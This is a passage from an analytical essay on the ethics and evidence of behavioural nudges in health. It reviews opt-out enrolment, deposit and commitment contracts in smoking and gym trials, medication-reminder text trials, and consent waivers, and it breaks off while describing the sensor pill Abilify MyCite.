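*A Pragmatic Trial of E-Cigarettes, Incentives, and Drugs for Smoking Cessation* (Halpern, Harhay and colleagues, 2018) describes a large workplace trial run through a website with Vitality, a company that provides wellness programmes to employers. Vitality already knew from health assessments which employees and spouses at 54 American companies smoked. The team emailed 6,131 of these smokers about the trial at least four times and enrolled everyone who did not opt out, without requiring a signature. Only 125 people (2%) opted out. Of the 6,006 smokers the team enrolled and randomised, only 1,191 (19.8%) ever logged in to the website.

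Everyone could get free motivational text messages and information about the benefits of quitting. Four of the five groups received a further offer. To count as abstinent for six months, smokers had to report at one, three and six months that they had quit, and confirm it each time with a urine or blood sample.

| Offer on top of information and text messages | Abstinent for six months |
|---|---|
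| Nothing further | 0.1% |
| Free cessation aids, such as nicotine patches or medication | 0.5% |
| Free e-cigarettes | 1.0% |
| Free cessation aids and $600 in rewards | 2.0% |
| Free cessation aids and a $600 redeemable deposit | 2.9% |

The rates are low partly because a smoker who quit without telling the team counted as still smoking. Among people who logged in, abstinence ranged from 2.9% with free cessation aids to 12.7% with the redeemable deposit. The smokers who logged in probably included nearly all the recorded quitters, because they made up about a fifth of all smokers in the trial, and the overall rate in each of the four groups with an extra offer was roughly a fifth of the rate among those who logged in. About half of the people abstinent at six months were still abstinent at twelve, six months after the payments stopped.

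"Redeemable deposit" is a misleading name, since the smokers deposited nothing. The team told each of them that an account held $600 for them, then took out $100, $200 and $300 if they failed to prove their abstinence at one, three and six months. Smokers in the rewards group earned the same sums by passing the same tests, so in both groups those who quit ended up with $600 and those who kept smoking got nothing. The deposit design relied on loss aversion, because that group had more reason to think of the money as already theirs. Halpern, in *Smoking Cessation in the Workplace*, calls it a "soft stick" and concludes that it worked no better than the reward. The difference in quit rates, 2.9% with the deposit and 2.0% with the reward, could be due to chance. Nobody in the deposit group had chosen the penalty, so their results cannot show whether they wanted one.

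We can't tell from the 2% refusal rate how many employees agreed to take part, because the team would have enrolled those who deleted the emails unread and those who disliked the idea but never replied, as well as those who read the emails and were pleased. Four in five smokers then ignored the website, even though people in two of the groups could have earned $600. Most of the people who did not refuse had probably paid the offer little attention.

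The investigators explained this design in the trial's registration, University of Pennsylvania's *Randomized Clinical Trial to Reduce Harm From Tobacco*. They wanted to imitate how an employer or insurer would introduce such a programme. They also argued that more than 75% of American smokers want to quit, and that a lengthy consent process would keep some of them from getting help. These are good reasons to offer everyone help, but the low uptake of Smoke Free showed that smokers can want to quit without agreeing to a particular programme.

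Some smokers in the workplace trial may not have wanted to quit. Halpern notes that the team included all known smokers at the companies, regardless of their interest in quitting. The registered plan was to give everyone the same quit date, a month after enrolment. Smokers who ignored the emails probably felt little pressure, but an app that tracked people's locations or messaged them all day because they had not opted out would be harder to defend.

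### When smokers had to pay a deposit

An earlier trial, reported in *Randomized Trial of Four Financial-Incentive Programs for Smoking Cessation* (Halpern, French and colleagues, 2015), used real deposits. It enrolled 2,538 employees of the pharmacy company CVS Caremark and their friends and relatives, all of whom smoked at least five cigarettes a day and were interested in learning about ways to stop. They signed a consent form online, knowing that the study would test different financial incentives but not which one they would get. Software then assigned them to usual care or to one of four programmes, which they could accept or decline.

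Two of the programmes paid about $800 in rewards to smokers who proved their abstinence at 14 days, 30 days and six months. The other two required smokers to deposit $150 by credit or debit card. Those who quit could expect to get the deposit back, plus about $650 in rewards. One programme of each kind was for individuals and the other was for groups of six, but the format made little difference to quitting.

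Of the smokers offered rewards, 90.0% accepted, compared with 13.7% of those offered deposits. In the later workplace trial, where agreeing took no effort and refusing took some, 2% refused. Here, smokers had to deposit $150 to agree, and 86% did not. The team counted smokers as declining if they had not paid within 60 days or by their quit date, whichever came first, so the 86% may include some who put it off or did not have $150 to spare, as well as those who rejected the idea.

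The 90% acceptance rate for rewards is weak evidence of what smokers thought of being paid, because accepting cost them nothing. Their willingness to pay a deposit is more informative, but the deposit was also partly a bet. In the individual programme, a smoker who paid $150 and stayed abstinent received $800, so anyone who put their chance of success above about 19% could expect to make money, whether or not they wanted the threat of a penalty. Carrera and colleagues exclude such deals from their definition of commitment contracts because people without any self-control problem might accept them for the profit.

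After six months, 15.7% of smokers offered rewards were abstinent, compared with 10.2% of those offered deposits and 6.0% of those given usual care. Among smokers who accepted the programme they were offered, 52.3% of those in the deposit programmes were abstinent, compared with 17.1% of those in the reward programmes. The smokers who paid a deposit were probably more determined to begin with, like those who took up Smoke Free.

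Halpern and colleagues used the random assignment to allow for this difference, and estimated that among people willing to accept either programme, abstinence was 13.2 percentage points higher with deposits than with rewards. The true difference could be from 3 to 23 points. So a deposit probably helps the few who accept it, but well over half of the raw 35-point gap came from differences in who accepted each programme.

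At 12 months, six months after the last payment, only about half of the people in each group who had been abstinent at six months proved that they still were. Only the reward programmes still did better than usual care. The real relapse rate may have been lower, because fewer of the people who said they had quit sent in a sample at 12 months, and relapse was much less common by self-report. Halpern and colleagues add that about half of quitters relapse after a course of nicotine replacement.

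Other evidence on whether the effects last is mixed. *Personal financial incentives for changing habitual health-related behaviors*, a meta-analysis of several kinds of behaviour, found that changes lasted up to three months after the incentives stopped. For smoking, a Cochrane review of 33 studies found high-certainty evidence that incentives improve long-term quit rates. *Vaping cessation interventions* cites that review and also describes a 2024 trial of 320 smokers with low socioeconomic status. In that trial, adding payments to counselling and medication made no significant difference after 26 weeks.

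After the 2015 trial, CVS planned to ask employees who smoked for a smaller deposit. According to Penn Medicine, they would deposit $50 and, if they tested negative for tobacco 12 months later, get it back plus $700. That would probably attract more people, but a smoker would need only about a 7% chance of success to come out ahead on average. Accepting an offer is weaker evidence that someone wanted a penalty when the deal is this good.

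### Agreeing before the money arrives

People are also more willing to risk money they don't yet have. Carrera and colleagues compiled earlier studies of contracts with penalties and found that, on average, 22% of people signed when their own money was at stake, compared with 47% when the money came from the researchers.

Anderson, Horn and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluation of Combined Financial Incentives and Deposit Contract Intervention for Smoking Cessation*, varied when they offered smokers a deposit contract. The 311 participants lived in Connecticut and had Medicaid, the public health insurance for Americans on low incomes. Most could earn up to $300 over two months for quitting and using support services. At the start, the team invited one group to promise that any earnings would go into a deposit contract on the website stickK, and 26 of 59 people (44%) agreed. After the two months,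 the team made a similar offer to the six people in another group who had qualified for it by quitting, and none accepted.

Six people are too few for a firm conclusion, but present bias could produce this pattern. People may be willing to risk $200 that is two months away, then become reluctant once they could spend it on groceries. It's not obvious which answer should carry more authority. Frankfurt's distinction favours the earlier one, since people gave it in a calm moment. But those who refused had already gone two months towards their goal and knew more about how they were coping. They may reasonably have thought that they no longer needed a penalty, though Anderson and colleagues had expected some to be overconfident at that point. The trial couldn't settle whether the contracts helped anyone stay off cigarettes, because so few people quit in the first two months that most contracts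 were never funded.

### Contracts to exercise more and contracts to exercise less

Carrera and colleagues directly tested whether people who sign commitment contracts want to be constrained. In their experiment, 1,248 members of a gym in the American Midwest answered questions online and then had their visits logged for four weeks.

The team first showed a random half of the members a graph of their own past visits. In the second and third of the three rounds, these members also estimated their average from the graph and read that earlier participants had overestimated their future attendance by about one visit a week. All the members then forecast how often they would come over the next four weeks, first without payment and then at six rates of pay from $1 to $12 a visit. For each rate, they also stated the largest fixed sum they would turn down to be paid per visit instead.

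Next, members chose between $80 outright and $80 that they would receive only if they came on at least 12 days. The second option can never pay more, so people usually choose it to put pressure on themselves. The team then offered the reverse, $80 outright or $80 only if members came on 11 days or fewer. In the first two rounds, the team repeated both offers with thresholds of 8 and 16 days. Finally, software picked one of the questions at random and used it to decide what the member would be paid for, which gave members a reason to answer truthfully.

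| Threshold | Chose the contract to attend at least this often | Chose the contract to attend less often than this | Share of the first group who also chose the second contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 days | 64% | 34% | 47% |
| 12 days | 49% | 31% | 43% |
| 16 days | 32% | 27% | 43% |

At the 12-day threshold, about a fifth of all members chose both the contract to exercise more and the contract to exercise less. A person might want pressure to exercise more, or to exercise less if they overdo it, but nobody has a use for both at once. Members who took one contract were also more likely than average to take the other.

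Carrera and colleagues explain this by noisy valuation, meaning that people overestimate or underestimate what a complicated offer is worth to them. These errors don't cancel out in a yes-or-no choice that few people should accept. Suppose that 5% of people want a contract and that everyone has a 10% chance of choosing wrongly. Then 4.5% of all people want the contract and accept it, while another 9.5% accept it by mistake. The total is 14%, nearly three times the real demand, and most of the people who signed did not want the contract. The people who make the largest errors will tend to accept contracts of both kinds. Others may accept both because they like saying yes, feel that they ought to, or assume that researchers would only offer something worthwhile.

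The team checked other explanations. Members could tell the two contracts apart, since those who expected to visit frequently thought themselves more likely to succeed with the "more" contract and less likely to succeed with the "fewer" contract. Carelessness did not explain the choices either. Only 3.5% failed an attention check, and excluding everyone who failed a check or made an obviously bad choice reduced demand for the "fewer" contracts only from 31% to 30%. Members who expected to exceed the limit by several visits chose a "fewer" contract nearly as often as those who rarely went to the gym, so the demand did not come only from people expecting easy money.

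### What better-informed members wanted

Without payment, members expected to visit the gym 11.5 times in four weeks but went 7.2 times. The fuller version of the information narrowed that gap. Roughly half of members wanted a contract to attend more, and the fuller version also lowered that share by about 8 percentage points. Members who realised they might miss the target could see that they might lose $80.

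This result matters because influence is legitimate only if people accept it when informed about it. Some members accepted a contract only because they were too optimistic about themselves. Most of the demand for contracts remained after members received the information, though part of that remaining demand may have been noise.

Members did want help to exercise more. Carrera and colleagues measured this by finding how large a fixed sum members would turn down in favour of a higher payment per visit. Someone who expects to make eight visits should value an extra $1 a visit at about $8. If they value it at more than that, they must also value the push to exercise. On average, members were willing to pay about $1.78 for each extra visit the higher payment would lead them to make. Learning about their self-control problem made members value this push more, even though it made them less likely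 to sign the contracts.

The contracts did change behaviour. In the third round, the team offered randomly chosen members $80 for at least 12 visits, with nothing as the alternative. Attendance rose by 3.5 visits among members who had chosen the 12-day contract and by 4.0 among those who had turned it down, so an incentive can evidently work just as well on people who didn't ask for it.

To judge whether the contracts left people better off, the team modeled members' choices to estimate consumer surplus, which here means the health benefits of extra visits minus the effort of making them and any money lost. By this measure, the average loss was $7.91 for members who took the 8-day contract, $18.69 for the 12-day contract and $10.51 for the 16-day contract.

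A rough calculation shows how this can happen. About 35% of the members who took up a contract missed its target, so with $80 at stake, signers gave up an average of $28. In the model, the 12-day contract produces about 2.5 extra visits per signer, worth about $24 at $9.66 each, before subtracting anything for the effort of going. Paying all members $1.90 a visit would raise average attendance by the same amount and do more good overall, because it would spread the extra visits over more people and days.

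The estimate comes from a model that uses the planner's preferences and treats the doer's impatience as an error, which is debatable. It covers one type of contract at one gym, where most members had links to a university. The $80 came from the researchers, and people might choose more carefully with their own money. Most importantly, the loss is an average calculated from a model rather than the members' own judgment, and some who earned their $80 with a month of regular exercise may have been delighted.

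### A contract that helped people keep exercising

*Incentives, Commitments and Habit Formation in Exercise* (Royer, Stehr and Sydnor, 2012), an earlier study by three of the same economists, found more encouraging results. It followed 1,000 employees at the headquarters of a large American company with its own gym. For four weeks, most could earn $10 a visit for up to three visits a week, while a control group was offered nothing. About half of those offered the payments were then offered a commitment contract. They could stake as much money as they liked on a promise not to go more than 14 days without visiting the gym over the next eight weeks. If they broke the promise, the money went to charity. The others who had been offered payments received an email encouraging them to keep to the same goal, with no mention of money.

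The payments roughly doubled the share of employees who used the gym in a given week, from about 20%. Once the payments stopped, most of the gain disappeared among employees who had only been paid. Over the next two months, their weekly attendance was 3 percentage points above the control group's, compared with 9 points for those offered a contract. From week 14 to week 52, after the contracts had expired, the group offered a contract still used the gym about 25% more than the control group, while the group that had only been paid showed no detectable difference. In the version that Royer and colleagues published in 2015, the contract group's increase was still detectable several years later.

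Only 12% of the employees offered a contract signed one. They staked an average of $58, some of it money they had just earned from the study, and 63% kept their promise. If the signers account for the whole 6-point difference, the contract must have raised their chance of visiting in a given week by about 50 percentage points. Royer and colleagues consider this plausible, because it is equivalent to someone who would otherwise never have gone visiting every other week. But many signers were already regular visitors, so the effect seems large. The offer may also have encouraged some people who did not sign, and chance may explain some of the difference. The group offered contracts had responded slightly more strongly to the payments even before the contracts were offered, though adjusting for this made little difference to the results.

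Employees who already exercised regularly, and so had less need of a contract, signed one about as often as the others, and their exercise did not measurably change. The contract may have spared them the effort of willpower, as the team suggests, or they may have been glad to bet on something they were going to do anyway. Among employees who exercised less than they wanted to, those who gave themselves at least an even chance of reaching their exercise target in the coming month were somewhat more likely to sign. None of these optimists in the control group reached their target.

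### Whether the two gym studies conflict

The two studies agree on most of what they both measured. In both, contracts increased attendance, over-optimistic people were more likely to sign, and more than a third of signers missed the target. The studies seem to conflict only if more exercise is taken to mean that signers were better off, which Royer and colleagues did not try to estimate. If the people who broke their promises had staked typical amounts, the average signer in Royer and colleagues' study lost about $21, though some may have minded less because the money went to charity.

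The contracts also differed in ways that could make one more attractive than the other. After a month of practice, the company's employees chose their own stake and needed only one visit every two weeks. The gym members had a fixed stake of $80 and, in the main version, a target of 12 visits in four weeks, although they averaged about seven.

The most important difference may be the length of the follow-up. Carrera and colleagues counted the benefits of only four weeks of exercise. If a contract starts a habit, as the company study suggests, the benefits continue after the risk of a penalty ends. In the gym model, a visit that present bias would have prevented is worth at most $4.39 after subtracting the effort. A member who lost $18.69 would therefore need at least five such visits later to make up the loss, or fewer if practice had made exercise easier. The company study makes this plausible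 for some signers, but it does not show that the gym members formed a habit.

A commitment contract can keep a group of people exercising and still be a bad deal for many who sign it. A signature shows that a person was willing to try the constraint, but it can't show that they would endorse it later, when better informed, because they sign first and some are mistaken about themselves or the offer.

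Choosing a second contract after trying one would be better evidence that a user wants the commitment than choosing the first. Carrera and colleagues cite a study by Kaur, Kremer and Mullainathan in which data-entry workers with signs of self-control problems were more likely to choose contracts, but only after repeated experience of them. An app could therefore start with a short contract and a small stake. When the contract ended, the app would show users how their attendance compared with their forecast and ask whether they wanted another. It should ask those who lost their money as well as those who kept it, and make declining as easy as signing.

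## Medication reminders and the choice between opt-in, opt-out and waived consent

A commitment contract puts no pressure on people until they sign it, but many patients get text messages about late prescriptions without having signed up for them. A health system can see from pharmacy records who is running out of medicine, and it can message thousands of patients cheaply. Asking each patient for permission first would be slow, and those who most need a reminder may be the least likely to reply.

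Researchers can handle consent in three main ways. Under opt-in consent, they enrol only people who have agreed. Under opt-out consent, they tell people about the study and enrol everyone who does not refuse. They can also ask an ethics board for a waiver of consent, which lets them run the study without individual informed consent. These arrangements can overlap, because a team with a waiver may still write to patients and respect their refusals.

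### How patients joined the Nudge study

The Nudge study, which Ho, Glorioso and colleagues report in *Personalized Patient Data and Behavioral Nudges to Improve Adherence*, combined a waiver of consent with an opt-out letter. It tested text reminders at three health systems in Colorado, among adults taking medicine for conditions such as high blood pressure, high cholesterol and diabetes. The team sent the letter to 13,444 patients. About 10% (1,396) mailed back a form refusing to take part, and 415 letters came back undelivered. The team then monitored everyone else's pharmacy records, and software assigned patients to a group once they had gone at least seven days without a refill that was due. Another 2,132 patients never had such a gap, which left 9,501 in the trial.

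The University of Colorado's *Information Sheet* (2020) told Denver Health patients that they did not have to do anything to join. It said the messages would come from a research team, not their doctor, and that the team would look at their refills, blood pressure, emergency visits and hospital stays. Under the protocol, *The NUDGE trial pragmatic trial to enhance cardiovascular medication adherence* (Glasgow, Knoepke and colleagues, 2021), patients had four weeks to return the refusal form.

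The letter was clear for anyone who read it. Sandy, Glorioso and colleagues acknowledge in *Leave me out* that they could not check whether patients had received or read it, or how well they understood the study. Some probably had not read it. When patients later replied to the reminders with questions, one of the two most common requests was for more information about the study.

Patients could also refuse because they misunderstood what the study involved. Sandy and colleagues looked at 906 patients who had refused by then, about half of whom filled in a survey about their reasons. The most common reason, given by 47%, was that taking part would require too much time, although it required almost none. About a fifth said they didn't need a reminder, 11% were worried about privacy and 7% didn't trust the researchers.

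Older, white and non-Hispanic patients were more likely to refuse. Sandy and colleagues welcome this, because Black and Hispanic patients are often missing from trials. But these patients may have refused less often only because fewer of them had read the letter. In slides for a talk also called *Personalized Patient Data and Behavioral Nudges to Improve Adherence*, Ho and Bull (2023) report that Black, Hispanic and Spanish-speaking patients were also less likely to leave after the messages had started. This makes it more likely that they were willing to take part, though some of them may have ignored the messages altogether.

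Patients could leave at any time by texting STOP. The slides report that 8.3% of 5,707 patients had done so, typically after almost three months. These patients had not opted out in response to the letter, so a study that relied on the letter alone would have counted them as willing. The STOP option is a simple form of ongoing consent, because it lets people reconsider once they know what the influence is like.

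It was not entirely clear what STOP did. Glasgow and colleagues describe it as full withdrawal from the study, but the information sheet warned that the team would keep viewing health data after the texts ended. Someone who objected more to the monitoring than to the messages would need to know which was true.

### The four groups and the scripted chatbot

The usual-care group received no messages. On days 1, 3, 5, 7 and 10 after randomisation, the second group got a plain text saying that a refill was due, unless they had already refilled. Patients who had already collected their medicine or still had some left could pause the reminders by replying DONE. About 9% of patients had no mobile phone and heard the same messages in automated calls.

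The third group got texts on the same schedule, written with techniques from behavioural economics. One congratulated patients on filling at least 60% of their prescriptions on time and urged them to reach 100%. Others told patients what people like them do, or asked for a small commitment. The team had tested the wording on 35 patients, who preferred direct messages and disliked jokes and emojis.

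The fourth group received similar persuasive texts, and patients who still had not refilled also got messages from a chatbot on days 5 and 9. It asked what was getting in the way, such as transport, cost or time. Patients replied with a number, and the chatbot suggested common solutions. For example, a patient who forgot their tablets could choose to set an alarm, keep a diary or involve a carer, and the chatbot would check a week later how that was going. The protocol calls this an "AI chat bot", but programmers had written every exchange in advance, so the chatbot's results are a poor guide to AI coaching agents. *New JAMA Study Shows Text Messages Can Be Ineffective* (Milzer, 2024) reports that the team planned to study such agents next.

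The reply options could also subtly pressure patients. In Ho and Bull's slides, an early version of one message asked patients why they had not refilled their medications, and the possible answers included "I don't like taking them". The final version named the drug and offered two numbered replies, one that the patient would refill it within two days and the other that they were still working on a plan. Neither was true for a patient who had decided against the drug, though they could reply in their own words or text STOP.

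### About eight more days of medicine a year

Ho and colleagues measured the proportion of days covered, which is the share of days on which a patient had medicine available, according to pharmacy records. The differences in the table are in percentage points and are adjusted for patients' characteristics, so they don't exactly match the raw figures beside them.

| Group | Days covered, first 3 months | Difference from usual care | Days covered, 12 months | Difference from usual care |
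|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual care | 56.2% | – | 60.6% | – |
| Plain reminder | 61.4% | 5.6 | 62.0% | 2.2 |
| Persuasive reminder | 61.1% | 4.8 | 62.3% | 2.0 |
| Persuasive reminder and chatbot | 61.6% | 5.2 | 63.0% | 2.3 |

The 12-month figure was the result the team had planned to test. Comparing three kinds of message with the same control group makes it more likely that at least one difference will arise by chance, so Ho and colleagues required a p-value below about 0.017 instead of the usual 0.05. (The p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the messages had no effect.) The three p-values were 0.02, 0.04 and 0.02, so none of the differences counted as significant. A small benefit is still plausible, but the trial did not establish one.

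The team added the three-month analysis afterwards, which usually calls for caution, but the early gain is probably real because it was large compared with its margin of error and nearly the same in all three groups.

For the plain reminder, a gain of 2.2% of a year is about eight days, with a margin of error from roughly one day to fifteen. About five of those days came in the first three months, when the gain was 5.6 points, and around three came in the other nine months. The refill records fit this pattern. The median gap that brought patients into the study lasted 15 days without messages and 9 or 10 with them. So the main effect was to bring one late refill forward by about five days. Reminders started again whenever a patient had a new gap, and later gaps were also a few days shorter, but this added little over the year.

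Emergency visits, hospital stays and deaths did not differ between the groups. Eight extra days of medicine would be unlikely to change them much.

Neither the persuasive wording nor the chatbot improved noticeably on the plain reminder, which makes the ethical question easier, at least for messages like these. Techniques that use people's wish to keep a commitment or be like others need more justification than simply telling them a refill is due, and there is little to justify them if they don't help anyone take more medicine.

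### Patients who replied and patients who said STOP

A later analysis seems much more favourable. *Engagement With Text Messaging Improves Cardiovascular Medication Adherence* (Shore-Plavec, Zucker and colleagues, 2025) compared patients in the three message groups who replied to at least one text with those who never replied. The repliers had medicine available on 71% of days and the others on 56%. After adjustment for age, health and other characteristics, the gap was 15 percentage points.

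Despite the paper's title, the gap probably reflects what kind of patient replies. Patients who texted STOP also did better than those who never replied, by nearly 10 points, and it is hard to see how prompting them to leave could have helped them so much. A patient who reads and answers texts is probably more organised, or at least has a working phone number on file. Many others replied DONE because they had already refilled, so their replies resulted from good adherence rather than causing it.

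The randomised comparison also puts an upper limit on how much replying could have raised adherence. About 47% of patients in the message groups replied. If replying had raised their adherence by 15 points and the texts had done nothing for anyone else, the average across the groups would have risen by about 7 points. The actual rise was about 2, and the margins of error extend only to about 4. Shore-Plavec and colleagues say they cannot determine causality. As with log-ins to iCanQuit, the link between replying and adherence is not a good enough reason to press people to engage more.

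### ADHERE-ASCVD and the first two weeks

A larger and more recent trial found a clear short-term effect. Kaiser Permanente's *Digital reminders increase statin prescription refills* (2026) describes ADHERE-ASCVD, a trial of 20,604 adults in Northern California with type 2 diabetes or fatty deposits in their arteries. All had been prescribed a statin, a drug that lowers cholesterol, and had filled the prescription less than 80% of the time over the past year. Three groups received an extra reminder by text, email or the health system's secure portal. The reminders explained why taking the drug regularly was important and how to order more. The fourth group received only the pharmacy's usual communication.

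Within 14 days, 14.4% of patients who were sent the extra message had refilled their statin, compared with 12.0% of those who were not. So for every 100 patients messaged, about 12 would have refilled anyway, about two refilled because of the message, and about 86 did not refill.

The team then randomised the patients who had not responded. Of those sent a second message, 13.0% refilled within the next two weeks, compared with 10.4% of those not sent one. Switching channels, for example from email to text, worked about as well as using the same channel again. By 28 days, 24.9% of the patients sent messages had refilled, compared with 21.2% of the control group, according to HCPLive's *ADHERE-ASCVD* (2026).

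A refill within 14 days doesn't show that the patient took the tablets or will order the next supply. Some patients may simply have ordered a week or two earlier than they otherwise would have. The wider gap at 28 days suggests that earlier ordering doesn't explain the whole effect, but many patients had received a second message by then, which could have brought more refills forward. *Extra reminders help, but statin refills still lag* (epocrates, 2026) reports that the investigators are following patients for a year. In the Nudge study, most of the extra days of medicine came in the first three months, so a lasting effect on statins would be surprising.

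A senior physician at Kaiser Permanente concluded that the number of reminders matters more than how they arrive. A health system that judged itself by refills could take this as a reason to keep sending reminders, even though some patients aren't forgetting their medication. Goutaudier and Hulot (2026), in *From digital reminders to artificial intelligence–enabled understanding*, distinguish patients who can't take a drug, for example because of its cost or side effects, from patients who choose not to because the expected benefit doesn't seem worth the burden. They add that understanding a treatment and declining it is very different from never having understood why a doctor recommended it. They would like AI tools to help patients weigh a drug's benefits and harms before starting it, not to "automate persuasion".

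Whether a reminder is legitimate depends partly on why the patient isn't taking the drug. It helps a forgetful patient do what they already want to do, but it presses a goal on a patient who has considered the drug and decided against it. Pharmacy records look the same in both cases. Health systems could tell them apart by letting patients send a reply such as "I've decided not to take this", which would stop the reminders and offer a conversation with a doctor or pharmacist.

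### Trials that randomised the invitation

Two trials at the University of Pennsylvania tested whether more people join a health programme when the invitation presents joining as the default. *Effect of opt-in versus opt-out framing on trial recruitment* (Shah, Coratti and colleagues, 2025) reports on recruitment for GAMEPAD, a trial of a walking programme for people with narrowed arteries, usually in the legs. *Behavioral Economic Framing for Enrollment and Retention of Patients* (Mehta, Teel and colleagues, 2025) reports on recruitment for a programme in which people with high blood pressure measure it at home and text in the readings.

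| | GAMEPAD, opt-in framing | GAMEPAD, opt-out framing | Blood pressure, opt-in framing | Blood pressure, opt-out framing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People invited | 3,909 | 1,267 | 171 | 168 |
| First contact | Email describing the study | Email presenting the study as part of standard care | Letter | Letter and a blood-pressure monitor |
| Follow-up by phone | None | Yes | Up to three calls | Up to three calls |
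| Had to agree before joining | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Gave consent | 3.1% | 8.8% | 33.9% | 37.5% |

Fewer people enrolled in GAMEPAD than consented, because they also had to complete surveys, set up a Fitbit and record a suitable number of steps for two weeks. The trial enrolled 1.0% of those invited with opt-in framing and 3.6% of those invited with opt-out framing.

Much of GAMEPAD's increase may be due to phone calls rather than the default, because a coordinator phoned only the patients in the opt-out group. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot separate the effect of the calls from that of the framing. In the blood-pressure trial, where both groups got calls, the framing and the free monitor together made a difference of only 3.6 percentage points, which could easily be due to chance. However, that trial was too small to rule out a moderate effect of framing.

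Neither trial tested real opt-out consent, since nobody joined without agreeing. As an example of a real default's effect, Sandy and colleagues cite a study of bowel-cancer screening in which 23.1% of people opted in when they had to ask, and only 2.5% opted out when they had to refuse. If the two groups were otherwise alike, about three quarters of people would neither ask nor refuse, so their participation depends on the default. The 10% who refused in the Nudge study and the 2% in the workplace smoking trial leave similarly large groups whose wishes nobody knows.

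Shah and colleagues were somewhat reassured that, after enrolment, people recruited with opt-out framing recorded their steps and completed the trial about as reliably as the others, so they do not seem to have been less motivated. But the comparison covered only 84 participants, and the surveys and two weeks of step-counting that preceded it would have removed most reluctant people.

The opt-out version of the GAMEPAD email may also have been dishonest, because it presented a research study as part of standard care. A patient might agree because they think their doctor recommends it or that refusing would mean missing part of their treatment. If the consent form corrected that impression, the email did little harm. Otherwise, some people agreed to something they had misunderstood, and this helped recruitment.

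### Authorising something and satisfying the rules

The philosophers Ruth Faden and Tom Beauchamp distinguish two meanings of consent in *A History and Theory of Informed Consent* (1986). The first is autonomous authorisation, in which a person intentionally permits someone to do something, with a substantial understanding of what it involves and without others substantially controlling the decision. The second is consent that is effective under an institution's rules, such as a signature on an approved form.

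Autonomous authorisation and consent that satisfies the rules can occur separately. A patient who signs a form unread has satisfied the rules but may have authorised very little. A mature fifteen-year-old may understand and want a treatment that the law does not let them approve. Faden and Beauchamp think institutions should design their rules with autonomous authorisation as the standard, while accepting that rules also have to be fair and workable.

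A patient can autonomously authorise messages without replying to an opt-out letter, if they read it, understand that doing nothing means joining, and don't reply because they are happy to join. Some patients in the Nudge study must have done this, but the researchers could not distinguish them from patients who threw the envelope away unopened. They did not have to, because the ethics board had waived consent.

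Routine care often relies on even weaker consent. *Interaction with SMS text-reminders correlate with improved medication adherence and readmission rates* describes a hospital in the southeastern United States that texted patients five minutes after a doctor sent off their prescription. The hospital treated their recorded communication preferences as consent. The texts linked to educational material and sometimes to discount coupons for the drug. A patient who once agreed to receive texts from a hospital may have been thinking of appointment times, so they agreed much more clearly to being texted than to attempts to change their behavior.

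### Waivers for low-risk messages

American rules let an ethics board waive consent if, among other conditions, a study poses no more than minimal risk and researchers could not practicably carry it out without the waiver. Symons, Zeps and colleagues (2020) warn in *International Policy Frameworks for Consent in Minimal-risk Pragmatic Trials* that many other countries have no equivalent rule. A design that is legal in Colorado may therefore be illegal elsewhere.

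The best argument for waivers is that requiring consent can leave out the patients who need reminders. Ho and Bull feared that asking for consent would fill the Nudge study with patients who already took their medicine reliably, so the trial would have measured the effect of reminders on people who didn't need them. Consent can also spoil a comparison with usual care, because patients who know that researchers are watching their refills may start to behave differently. And pharmacies already send reminders without running a trial, so it would be odd to make testing reminders harder than sending them untested.

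*Automated Text Message–Based Program to Improve Uncontrolled Blood Pressure* (Bressman, Profka and colleagues, 2024) gives similar reasons for waiving consent in its trial. Both groups received usual care, the texts carried minimal risk, patients could leave at any time, and requiring consent would have made the results less applicable to ordinary patients.

Their trial also shows that researchers with a waiver of consent can still ask people before enrolling them in a programme. The team randomised 300 patients without consent, but the 150 assigned to the programme first got a text that described it and explained how to opt out. They then had to confirm their address and choose a monitor. About a fifth declined, 15% never responded, and 65% completed enrolment. Mehta and colleagues likewise had a waiver for sending invitations and using the control group's records, but asked for consent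 before monitoring anyone's blood pressure. In the Nudge study, the waiver covered the influence itself, since patients were sent the texts without having to accept them.

One argument against waivers is that patients care about more than medical risk. A text that names a drug can reveal an illness to anyone who glances at the phone. The Nudge team also followed people's refills and hospital visits for research, which some patients would want to decide about for themselves. Ho and Bull surveyed 1,526 participants about the messages, and only 100 replied. Of those, 27% had concerns about privacy and 28% had found the messages confusing, though 64% were mostly or completely satisfied. These percentages are weak evidence about the participants who didn't reply, but the survey was the closest the team came to asking patients whether they endorsed what it had done.

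Another objection is that "impracticable" can gradually come to mean "inconvenient". Rethinking Clinical Trials, an online guide to research in ordinary healthcare, notes that the term is hard to define. Researchers have obtained consent from very large numbers of people in other trials, so a trial's size alone doesn't make consent impracticable.

A waiver of consent removes only the duty to ask people for permission, so researchers can still tell them about the study. Rethinking Clinical Trials' *New Living Textbook Chapter Explores Decentralized Elements of Pragmatic Clinical Trials* (2025) quotes researchers who conclude that teams working under a waiver should inform participants by default, partly because this shows respect and lets people raise concerns.

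For a few plain reminders about a drug that the patient's own doctor prescribed, waiving consent seems reasonable if patients get a letter and an easy way to stop. The intrusion is small, and an opt-in trial would miss the people researchers most need to learn about. The argument gets weaker as messages become more frequent or persuasive, or require more personal data, because more of the people who stayed silent would object if they knew. A waiver settles only whether the research may go ahead. Under the working definition of legitimate influence, people still have to accept the messages when informed about them, so a team that didn't ask them at the start has even more reason to ask later.

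Ongoing consent is one way to do that, but whether it works depends on the details. Bressman and colleagues sent an extra text to patients who had ignored three weekly reminders in a row, asking whether they needed help or no longer wanted to take part. This was considerate, but the reminders continued if the patient ignored that text too. Stopping them after a long silence, with an easy way to restart, would suit people who had lost interest. It would also cut off some who were reading the texts and acting on them without replying, so the final message would need to explain that the reminders were about to stop. Consent terms for AI coaches will also have to cover what happens when a user stops replying.

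### Abilify MyCite, the pill with a sensor

A sensor inside a tablet can show whether a patient swallowed it, which refill records can't. In November 2017 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved Abilify MyCite, a version of the antipsychotic drug aripiprazole made by the Japanese company Otsuka. Doctors could prescribe it for schizophrenia, for some episodes of bipolar disorder, and alongside an antidepressant for depression. Each tablet contained a sensor the size of a grain of sand, developed by Proteus Digital Health. Stomach fluid activated the sensor, which sent a signal to a patch on the patient's body. The patch sent the time of the dose to a phone app, where patients could also record their mood and how well they had rested.

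On paper, the consent was far more detailed than in any of the reminder trials. Patients had to agree to use the system and could choose who saw the data. *The New York Times* reported when the system was approved that patients could share the data with their doctor and up to four other people, and later use the app to block any of them. They could also take off the patch or ask for ordinary aripiprazole, the same drug without the sensor.

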